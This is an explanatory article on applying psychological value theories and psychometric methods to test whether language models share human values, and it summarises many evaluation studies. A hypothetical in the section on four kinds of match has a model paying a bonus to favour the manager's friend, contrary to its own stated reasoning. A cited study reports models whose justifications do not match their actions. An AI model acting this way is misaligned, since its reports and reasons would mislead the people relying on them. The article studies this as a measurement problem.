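# Using psychological theories to evaluate whether AI systems share human values

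## What value alignment is and what psychology offers it

Value alignment is the aim of making an AI system act in accordance with the values of a person or group, however those values are defined. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the underlying concern in 1960, before the field existed, when he warned that people who build machines they cannot easily interrupt should be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want. Most current work concerns language models, AI systems trained to predict text and then trained further to act as assistants or agents. People ask them about money, illness and family quarrels, and companies let them carry out tasks unsupervised, so it matters which consideration determines their behavior when two conflict.

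Psychologists have been measuring what people value for about a century. They have questionnaires, bargaining games, rating scales for emotion and experiments on how beliefs change, and researchers now apply all of these to language models. To follow that work, a reader needs a rough idea of how a language model produces its answers.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers repeatedly adjust the system so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to a question and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to score answers roughly as people would, and developers adjust the first model to produce answers that score highly. A prompt is the text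 that a user or experimenter gives the finished model. A persona is an instruction in the prompt to answer as a particular person, such as a 60-year-old nurse. Because the model computes probabilities for the next word and usually draws at random from them, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, which are called repeated samples. Researchers often collect dozens of these and treat them like survey responses, even though they all come from one model rather than from different people.

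### Why "human values" has to be made precise

Suppose a manager asks a model to divide a $1,000 bonus between two workers. Ana finished 70 orders, while Ben finished 30 and spent the rest of his time training a new colleague. Telling the model to follow human values doesn't determine how to divide the money, because people value equal treatment, reward for output, help given to others and loyalty to an employer, and these values justify different splits. Without a definition of value alignment, a tester could accept almost any answer.

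The research literature has often left the definition out. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers from a search that ran up to November 2023, and coded 85 of them in full. They found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow, where a paper had one at all. This is the more striking because their screening favoured papers that at least attempted a definition. (A single person did all the coding, so another reader might have drawn the themes somewhat differently.)

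Papers in that literature also used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. McKinlay and colleagues suggest keeping them apart. A value is general and abstract, a goal is a value applied to a particular setting, and a preference ranks particular options. The distinction has practical consequences. In one of their examples, a social media user wants entertainment, and a recommender system learns to supply it. Later the same user decides to protect their mental health and stop scrolling, but may well keep clicking out of habit. A system that infers values from clicks will continue to optimize for the old goal.

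Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers. The team, led from Google Research, started with four heavily cited papers on training models from human feedback, gathered 576 later papers that cite them, and kept those in which value alignment was a central concern. Of the 94 papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences as a stand-in for values, typically a rater's choice between two answers, and only 9% based values on principles. Almost all (91%) named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. One of the four starting papers, OpenAI's 2022 account of training models to follow instructions, did name a group. It described its target as the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

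Some of these percentages are more reliable than others. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 89% of the time on whether it treated values as measurable. They agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. (Kappa tends to be low when most answers fall in one category, as they did here.) The annotators agreed about half the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the study's figure of 53% for "fixed" deserves little weight. The 82% figure is partly a product of where the search began, because papers that cite work on human feedback tend to use human feedback.

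That probably explains an apparent conflict between the reviews. McKinlay and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed took their idea of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Smart and colleagues found few papers with any explicit theory. McKinlay's review drew on a general computer science database and included much work on machine ethics and multi-agent systems, while Smart's followed the methods that companies use to train language models. Psychological theory therefore seems to have been common in research that designed value-aligned systems on paper, but scarce in the work closest to deployed products.

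McKinlay and colleagues also distinguish technical alignment, the problem of getting a system to follow chosen values, from normative alignment, the problem of choosing them. Psychology is relevant to both, but not equally. Jin and Liu (2025), in *From Human Mind to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that studies of real moral preferences can keep correcting our understanding of what people care about, but cannot replace ethics, because the fact that people hold a value does not show that it is justified.

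### What a construct is, and its two uses

Psychology mainly offers a way to study properties that researchers cannot observe directly. Psychologists call such a property, for example fairness concern or anger, a construct, and they infer it from answers or behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic definition: "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Positing a construct means predicting that someone who has the attribute will probably act in a certain way in a certain situation.

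Their own illustration shows the reasoning, and it needs one piece of statistics. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that tells how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Does the test measure proneness to anxiety? It might equally measure academic ambition. So the investigator looks further. The scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The ambition reading now looks poor and the anxiety reading looks good. No single result settled it. (The definition speaks of attributes "of people", and whether the same chain of inference holds for a language model is a real question.)

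Researchers use a second statistic, the effect size Cohen's *d*, to compare a model's average score with a human baseline, the results of people on the same test. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A *d* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

Researchers use psychological constructs to set targets for training AI systems and to test finished ones. A developer who wants a model to show concern for fairness, for example, might use a psychological account of that concern to write training examples or score answers. To test a finished system, researchers can give it a questionnaire or a game and compare the results with a human baseline. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 175 papers and found that psychological theories were used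 at every stage of development, from the choice of training data to evaluation. Jin and Liu support both uses. They propose systems with several human-like motives, including empathy, concern for reputation and expected reciprocity, as well as standard moral assessments for AI.

The two uses can interfere with each other. If a developer trains a model on the items of a fairness questionnaire and then reports its score on that questionnaire, the score shows little more than that training worked on those items. A convincing test needs situations that the training did not cover, and a construct helps because it makes predictions about them.

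### Four things that could match

Even when the construct is clearly defined, "the model matches people" can mean at least four things. The model may match people in its verdicts (the answers given), its reasons (the considerations offered for those answers), its conduct (what the system does when it can act) or its internal process (what produces the answers).

In the bonus example, suppose a survey finds that most people would pay by output and give Ana $700. When asked for a fair split, the model also answers $700 for Ana and $300 for Ben, and like most people it cites the number of orders as the reason. The manager then connects the model to the payroll software and tells it to pay the bonus, mentioning in passing that Ben is an old friend. The model pays each worker $500, so its conduct doesn't match the survey even though its verdict and reasons did.

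Even if the model had paid Ana the $700, we could still doubt that it did so because she finished more orders. A tester could check by swapping the figures, so that Ben had finished 70 orders and Ana 30. If the model still gives Ana $700, the number of orders did not determine its answer. It may have given the larger sum to whichever name came first in the prompt, and its explanation may have been plausible but unrelated to the actual cause.

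Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the model's verdicts, 33 also have the model justify its answers, and only two place it in an interactive scenario where its choices change what happens next. The shortage of interactive tests matters because, on their reading of the evidence, models understand moral concepts much better than they behave, and a good score for understanding does not predict good behaviour.

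Asking a model for its reasons helps, up to a point. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts a distinction between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is producing them for appropriate reasons. The worry is the "facsimile problem", in which a model might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *MoReBench* (2025), which scores the reasoning as well as the decision, found that models averaged only 41.5% on the logic of their moral reasoning, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found models identifying and weighing moral considerations at least as well as human experts. The tests differ, so the results are not a clean measure of progress, but the quality of the reasoning is no longer the obvious weak point. A model with this skill could still behave as in the payroll case. *Reasoning or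 Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found some whose stated justifications did not match their chosen actions.

Internal process is the hardest of the four to compare, partly because psychologists dispute how people reach moral judgements. Different processes can also produce similar results. Liu and colleagues note that language models perform comparably to people on many tests of language while apparently processing it differently. An evaluator can ignore process if they only want the model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but not if they want to know what it will do in a new situation. Even then, the process need not be human-like, but it has to respond to the right features of the case. Evaluators can check this by swapping the order counts.

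### Matching the average or matching the spread

People also disagree with one another, so "the human answer" is ambiguous. Suppose half of the people in a survey would split the bonus equally, giving Ana $500, and half would give her $700. A model that always answers $600 matches the average but matches no respondent's answer. The alternative standard is to match the distribution of answers, which means that over repeated samples the model should give each answer about as often as people do.

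In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models against this standard. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas, averaging 32 human judgements each, from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They reworded the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them, then put each dilemma to each of ten models as many times as it had human judgements. They measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 55% of people find something acceptable and the model approves every time, the model agrees with the majority, but the gap is 0.45.

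The models came close to people when nearly everyone agreed, but when opinion was evenly divided, the average gap for the GPT models, the best single performers overall, rose to about 0.34. In these divided cases, models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Giving them personas with varied ages and genders did not help. The models also relied on a narrower range of values in their reasoning. Nine of their ten most frequent values were also in the human top ten, but the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. The exact figures may not carry over, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and Reddit commenters do not represent humanity as a whole. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found the same pattern in choices between patients who need a transplant, where models often sided with the majority in clear cases but were far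 more uniform than people in contested ones. Further training on a small number of human decisions reduced the difference but did not remove it.

It is not obvious that a model should reproduce the spread of human answers. Someone who asks for advice once gets one answer, which may serve them badly if it is drawn at random in proportion to public opinion. The case for matching the spread is stronger when one system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, because always following the majority would turn a slight majority view into the outcome for everyone. Under other proposals, a model would present the range of reasonable views in one reply or adopt a particular group's outlook on request. Developers have so far done little to train models to match the spread directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that plenty of work audits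 models for misalignment, but few papers try to fit a model's range of answers to the human one.

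## Theories of personal values and moral concerns, and how models are scored on them

To compare a model's values with those of the average person, or with the range of values people hold, testers need a list of things people value and a way to turn answers into scores. Many studies of language models take both from Schwartz's theory.

### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz defines a value as a broad goal that a person considers desirable and that guides their choices in many situations. *Understanding values* adds that values are tied to feelings, so a person who prizes independence will probably resent a boss who checks every email. The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, with definitions close to those in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026).

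| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Openness to change |
| Achievement | Success through competence | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint under social norms | Conservation |
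| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to us | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The last row connects back to the first, so universalism is next to self-direction. (The groups have soft edges. Hedonism borders on self-enhancement, and some researchers count it there.)

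Neighbouring values are compatible because one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. When Ben took time from his own orders to train a colleague, he served benevolence but gave up some achievement. The two main conflicts are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. According to Schwartz (2022), people everywhere experience both, and narrower conflicts, such as power against universalism, are nearly universal.

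Researchers can test the circular order by checking whether people who give one value a high priority tend to give its neighbours a fairly high priority and its opposites a low one. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), Schwartz reports supporting evidence from 82 countries. Individuals differed substantially in their priorities, but the average ranking of values was similar in most societies. A model could therefore match the average ranking in almost any country and still be a poor guide to the people who live there. Schwartz and several colleagues (2012) also divided the values more finely, into 19. Universalism, for example, became concern for people, care for nature and tolerance.

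Schwartz distinguishes values from attitudes, norms and personality traits, which are easily confused with them. An attitude is a judgement of something specific, such as a manager's dislike of paying by output. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, whatever they personally want. A personality trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and it may not match what the person thinks is important. For example, a timid person may prize adventure. These distinctions matter for models because testers often have to infer a model's values from its answers to attitude questions or from the way it usually replies.

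### Two theories of what morality contains

Schwartz's list includes goals that few people would call moral, such as excitement. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, covers only the considerations people use to judge right and wrong. It holds that there are several separate considerations, usually listed as five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Later versions add liberty. People weigh these considerations differently. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek found that political liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly.

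The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues proposed a rival theory, morality as cooperation. They argue that moral rules solve problems that arise when people live together, and that each type of problem has its own type of rule. Their seven types of rule concern helping family, loyalty to one's group, returning favours, bravery, deference to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property.

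The two theories disagree most plainly about purity. Moral foundations theorists include it because many people condemn acts they find degrading even when nobody gets hurt. Curry leaves it out because it does not solve a distinct problem of cooperation. He also divides care, since duty to one's own child and kindness to a stranger solve different problems, and his list has separate entries for property and bravery.

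Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, labelled 140 moral statements under both theories. They classed the duty to support one's family as care and loyalty under moral foundations, and as kinship under the cooperation theory. One statement holds that people who contribute more to a joint project deserve a larger share, and another that very different pay for the same work is unjust. Both count as fairness under moral foundations, but the cooperation labels separate them into reciprocity and the distribution of resources. (These labels go well beyond Curry's seven, and include the environment and pleasure.) A tester who used only the foundations might therefore record "fairness" whether a model divided Ana and Ben's bonus by output or equally. The choice of theory also affects whether a model that ignores purity seems to lack a basic part of human morality.

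A tester can reasonably find both lists too short. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) uses Schwartz's theory partly because the six moral foundations leave out honesty and creativity.

### From ratings to scores

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments* presents the four questionnaires Schwartz has developed. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate items such as "social justice" directly. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. The European Social Survey has long used a 21-item version of the portraits, which Schwartz and colleagues recently revised into 20 shorter, simpler items (Schwartz, 2025).

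For the 21-item version, the German social science institute GESIS recommends a procedure that comes to three steps:

1. Reverse the ratings. Respondents answer on a scale where 6 means "not like me at all", so the tester flips it to make higher numbers mean greater importance.
2. Average the items that belong to each value. Benevolence has two items and universalism has three.
3. Centre the scores, by subtracting the respondent's own average rating from each of them.

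That average includes every item in the questionnaire, as specified in the instructions for a similar short form, the *Twenty Item Values Inventory (TwIVI) & Ten Item Values Inventory (TIVI)*.

The third step corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. Some respondents call almost everything very important, while others keep the top of the scale for one or two items. Suppose that a person rates benevolence, security and power 6, 5 and 4, and a model rates them 7, 6 and 5. The model seems to value all three more than the person does. But the person's average is 5 and the model's is 6, and after subtraction both have the same scores:

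- Person: 6 − 5 = +1, 5 − 5 = 0, 4 − 5 = −1
- Model: 7 − 6 = +1, 6 − 6 = 0, 5 − 6 = −1

Their priorities are identical. In Schwartz's theory, the priorities are what count, because values affect a decision mostly when they conflict. Someone who has to choose between helping a friend and gaining status can't decide just by knowing that both are important.

Centring hides how much a respondent cares about the values overall. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 would also become +1, 0 and −1, even if the respondent cared little about anything on the list. Centring also makes the scores depend on one another. If one goes up, at least one other has to go down, which can produce negative correlations that come from the arithmetic rather than from the respondents. Schwartz's manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), therefore distinguishes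 analyses that should use centring from those that should not. Scoring a model this way assumes that its ratings mean roughly what a person's do, which is open to doubt.

### Comparing ratings: ValueCompass

ValueCompass is an early attempt to compare models with people on Schwartz's full list. Shen and colleagues wrote scenarios in which an AI assistant helps someone in healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public finance, and set each of the four in seven countries. The 112 respondents, four for each combination of country and scenario, rated 56 specific values, such as "wealth" and "equality", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or marked them as irrelevant. Five models rated the same values under eight versions of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the results.

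They then reduced every rating to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases that people put in a category and adds few others. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.529 across the countries, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.405. All five models scored lowest for India. People often wanted the assistant to uphold national security, but the models' ratings were largely against this. Ratings from both people and models favored being capable and successful.

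It would be a mistake to read 0.529 as the degree to which models share human values.

The respondents rated the values that an AI assistant should uphold rather than their own, and many dismissed wealth or an exciting life as irrelevant because an AI is not human. An example prompt for the models instead has the model imagine that it comes from the United States and state how strongly it agrees with each value.

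Shen and colleagues also did not centre the ratings, so a general difference in willingness to agree would count as a difference in values. People agreed with more of the 56 values than DeepSeek-R1 did. In the example above, with a cut-off of 5.5, the person would be scored as endorsing only benevolence and the model as endorsing both benevolence and security, although their priorities are the same. The researchers coded disagreement as 1 and agreement as 0, so a standard F1 score would reward a model for rejecting the values people reject, and would tend to be low where people reject very few.

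### Forcing a ranking: Q-sorts

Respondents to a rating scale can approve of everything. A Q-sort prevents this by making them place a fixed set of statements in columns from lowest to highest priority, with a set number of places in each column. Zheng and colleagues, in a study from June 2026, used 140 statements and nine columns. Only eight statements could go in the top column and eight in the bottom one, with 28 in the middle. The test was symmetric, meaning that people and models sorted the same statements under the same quotas. (The models ranked all 140, and a program then cut the ranking into columns.)

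Thirty-five people from 22 countries took part. The researchers looked for groups of people with similar sorts and found three typical viewpoints. The most common, which they named Empathic Protection, fit 22 participants. Civic Decency fit eight and Liberty & Accountability fit five. Twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families each completed 20 sorts, ten at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

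Zheng and colleagues tested whether models organise the statements as people do, beyond agreeing on a few favourites. They mapped the statements for people and for each model, putting statements close together if they were placed similarly across sorts, and checked whether pairs that were close on the human map were also close on the model's. The highest correlation at the lower temperature was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced almost the same sort every time but had a correlation of −0.033, so consistency did not indicate similarity to people. Newer models did not reliably do better.

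These low numbers are hard to interpret because the two maps come from different kinds of variation. The human map reflects three viewpoints among different people, while a model's map reflects whatever changed between ten runs of the same system. A model could match the priorities of one human viewpoint, apart from small random variation, and still get a correlation near zero. A model that never varied between runs would get no score, as happened with two Qwen models.

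A simpler check in the same study avoids this difficulty. The researchers took each model's average sort and correlated it with whichever human viewpoint it matched best. The median was 0.143 and the maximum 0.332, so the resemblance is still weak. But when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the different wordings correlated at only 0.099 at the lower temperature and 0.302 at the higher one. With so little agreement between a model and itself, a poor match with people may reflect an unstable ranking more than a settled difference in priorities. (They ran each wording only three times, so these two figures are rough.)

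The usefulness of a forced ranking also depends on its statements. Of the 140 statements, 42 concerned the welfare and just treatment of people in general, one concerned pleasure, and none concerned stimulation. Only eight fell squarely under self-enhancement. Participants therefore mostly ranked decent principles against one another, so the test could reveal little about how they weigh helping others against getting ahead. Because the quotas fix how many statements go in each column, a Q-sort also discards the overall level of endorsement, as centring does.

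### Comparing distributions

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the full spread of human and model scores, whereas ValueCompass averaged its respondents and the Q-sort study reduced 35 people to three viewpoints. The paper's human baseline was about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers put 242 of the survey's questions to 106 models, pairing each question with 625 background situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank. Each model therefore answered about 150,000 queries. The researchers converted the human and model answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values.

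To compare two distributions they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move and reshape a distribution to turn it into the other. They approximated each distribution by a bell curve in ten dimensions. For a single value, the formula is then

*W*² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If people average 0.5 on security with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then *W*² = 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the difference in means accounts for 90% of it. This split distinguishes a model with the wrong average from one with the right average but too little variety.

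The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the means. Models also varied less, and 11 of the 21 examined most closely had a smaller spread than the least varied country. Models' distances from the global human average ranged from 0.410 for a small Hunyuan model to 1.505 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.608.

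How much these results reflect values depends on how survey answers are converted to scores. The survey covers religion, politics and economics, so each question had to be matched to Schwartz's values. Zhang and colleagues had five language models do the matching and took a majority vote. All five matched the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz calls concern for people close to us benevolence. A respondent who considers friends very important therefore scores higher on stimulation. People's answers are scored the same way, so the matching doesn't by itself create a gap between models and people. But it makes the names of the dimensions unreliable, including stimulation, which was the top value of nine of the 12 closed models.

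A vote among models corrects independent errors but not shared ones, and Chetvergov and colleagues found many shared errors. They had models name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. Averaged over 20 models, the first choice was right 68% of the time, and half of the wrong choices were values next to the correct one on the circle. The models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts, but made the opposite mistake in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts. People find the task difficult too; two human annotators agreed on just 62% of the texts. Even so, errors that run mostly in one direction will distort a value profile, whereas random disagreements would partly cancel out.

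Two features of the scoring could also affect the size of the gap. First, the published formula has no centring step, so part of the difference in means may come from a general tendency to choose answers at one end of the scale. Second, the human spread comes from differences between people, who each gave one answer per question, while a model's spread comes from differences between background situations. The researchers averaged over the model's possible answers in each situation, which removes some of its variation.

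A very different method also supports the finding that models are less varied than people. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, had people in 14 language communities read summaries of 14 novels and write down the moral of each story, producing 588 morals in total. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals similar in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred the models' morals. But these differed less from one language to another and expressed a narrower set of values, as Russo and colleagues also found with Reddit dilemmas. Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked AI-generated, which could have exaggerated the contrast, but the results held when they put the discarded morals back.

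### Starting from conversations instead of a theory

All of these studies except the story experiment fix the list of values in advance and elicit answers that testers can score against it. *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, instead drew its list from conversations and looked for those values in real use. Anthropic started with 3,307 values that it had identified in earlier conversations and grouped them by hand into 339. It then sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The sample covered three models and 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Claude labelled each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

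A statistical procedure then looked for values that tend to appear together and produced four axes:

- deference against caution
- warmth against rigor
- depth against brevity
- candor against execution, meaning open uncertainty against a polished and confident result

Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that the comparison would not just reflect what people asked about. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution (by 0.24 standard deviations) and depth (0.23), and Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth (0.17). Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigor in English and Russian. People who ask about the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian might therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Differences between models were small compared with the variation between conversations, and the four axes together accounted for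 only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

Opposites on these axes differ from those in Schwartz's theory, where power opposes universalism because pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Here, warmth opposes rigor because Claude's replies tend to express less of one when they express more of the other, though a good teacher can have plenty of both. Some of the axes also describe manner more than goals. A psychologist would probably call brevity a style or a trait, and the extra warmth in Hindi could be Claude following a conversational norm.

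This method can detect things that Schwartz's questionnaires were never meant to cover, such as whether an assistant warns people about risks they haven't mentioned, and it is less artificial than asking a model to rate "wealth". But it can miss values that ordinary requests seldom involve. A model's attitude to power, for example, might not show in a conversation about a cover letter. Claude's labels could also introduce errors of the kind that Chetvergov and colleagues measured. Above all, the study has no human baseline, so it can show that one Claude model is warmer than another but not whether either resembles people. To test that, researchers would need to have human advisers answer the same requests, then label the advisers' replies in the same way.

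## Whether a questionnaire written for people measures the same thing in a model

Comparing a model's questionnaire score with a human baseline makes sense only if the score reflects the same thing in the model as in people. Psychologists face this problem whenever they give a test to a new group, for instance after translating it, and they have standard ways of checking. Most of the evidence on language models comes from personality questionnaires, which have large human baselines. These usually measure the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and get upset). Traits differ from values, but people report both on similar rating scales, so value questionnaires could have many of the same faults.

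### Reliability, validity and invariance

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes several kinds. A questionnaire has internal consistency if scores on the items meant to measure one construct rise and fall together. It has test-retest reliability if the same respondent scores similarly on another occasion, and parallel-forms reliability if differently worded versions give similar scores.

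Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A reliable test can lack it, as shoe size would if it were used to measure concern for fairness. Lin treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation of the scores, so evidence that a questionnaire works for people doesn't automatically carry over to models. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, which requires that the attribute exist and that changes in it cause changes in the score. They compare a model taking a personality test to a robot arm wearing a heart-rate monitor. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died, because it has no pulse.

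Measurement invariance is the condition that equal scores mean equal amounts of a construct in two groups, here people and models. A simple model of how someone answers one item shows how it can fail:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the part of the answer that stays the same whatever the level of the construct, and the error covers everything else.

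Suppose the item is "It matters to me that people share rewards fairly", rated from 1 to 5. A person and a model both have a fairness concern of 3, the loading is 1 for both, and there is no error. The person's intercept is 0, but the model tends to agree with statements, which raises its intercept to 1.

- Person: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3
- Model: 1 + 1 × 3 = 4

A tester who takes the scores at face value will report that the model cares more about fairness, although the two are equal.

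Different loadings cause a less obvious problem. If the model's intercept were 1.5 and its loading 0.5, the model and the person would both score 3 at a level of 3, and the test would seem to work. But at a level of 5, the person would score 5 and the model only 4.

Psychologists call a test metrically invariant if the loadings are equal in both groups, and scalar invariant if the intercepts are equal too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before researchers compare the average scores of people and models. Metric invariance isn't enough, because the comparison in the first example is wrong even though the loadings are equal.

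### When reverse-worded items cancel the bias

Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, such as "I don't mind when people share rewards unfairly", where agreement indicates less of the trait being measured. On a 1-to-5 scale, the tester flips these answers by subtracting them from 6. If a model's concern for fairness is 3, it should answer 3 to both a normally worded item and a reverse-worded one, but its habit of agreeing makes it answer 4 to both. The flipped answer is 6 − 4 = 2, and the average of 4 and 2 is 3, the correct score.

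The bias toward agreeing cancels completely only if the questionnaire has as many reverse-worded items as ordinary ones. With eight ordinary items and two reversed ones, the model would score 3.6. The bias also has to be equally strong for both kinds of item, and the model's unbiased answers can't be at the ends of the scale, because a respondent who already answers 5 can't agree more.

The centring step in Schwartz's scoring procedure also removes this bias, as long as it raises every rating equally.

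Reverse-worded items don't correct for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A biased respondent agrees that fair sharing matters and denies being indifferent to unfair sharing. Once the reverse-worded item's score is flipped, both scores are higher, exactly as they would be if the respondent cared more about fairness. Centring doesn't help much either, because some values are more admirable than others, so the bias raises their ratings by different amounts.

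Balanced wording can also make a meaningless set of answers look human. A model that gives the same answer to every item scores 3 on a balanced questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages in one Big Five sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so this model would look like a fairly typical person. A score near the human average is therefore weak evidence that a test works.

### What happened when models took the tests

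In an early check, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item personality test online. To measure the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, the researchers reversed the scores on the reverse-worded items and subtracted their average from the average for the other items. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This subtraction counts the bias twice, so GPT-4's answers were 0.3 points too high and the other two models' were about 0.75 points too high. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

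The researchers also tested whether the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire form five clusters, one for each trait, as human answers do. The clusters appear in human data because people who agree with one item about being outgoing, for example, tend to agree with the others. Each model filled in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times while playing different personas, and none produced the five clusters. The researchers then measured how well the answers fitted the expected structure, using an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is acceptable. When they treated each trait as a single cluster, people scored 0.79 and GPT-4 scored 0.78. When they allowed each trait three sub-scales, as the questionnaire's designers had, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

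These models are now old. In the best recent test, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2. They averaged each respondent's answers to the ordinary items and, separately, to the reversed items, without flipping the reversed answers. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool", and the correlation between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in which end of the scale they favour, the correlation will be positive.

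The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 for 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the models. Under the measurement model that Meyer and colleagues used, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, this gives (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% in people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% in models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models.

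The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that over 80% of any given model's answer is bias. If the models had similar traits, even modest bias would produce high percentages. The panel also consisted mostly of small and medium-sized open models, five of which gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models did better, with bias that matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

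Meyer and colleagues also found that the bias went in both directions, with some models favouring the low end of the scale. That counts against the explanation Sühr and colleagues suggested in 2023, that human raters reward models for agreeing with them, because such rewards should push all models the same way. The problem persisted when the models made choices instead of describing themselves. In lottery tasks, for instance, a model may favour the option labelled B whether or not it is the risky one.

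#### Answers that look good

Desirability bias is harder to isolate because it resembles a real trait. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues isolated it in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) by varying how many items they gave a model at once. When GPT-4 got 20 items together instead of one, its scores for the four admired traits rose and its neuroticism score fell, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Llama 3's scores shifted by 0.98 when the batch grew from one item to ten. GPT-4's personality presumably doesn't depend on the length of the questionnaire, so the shift must come from the testing conditions.

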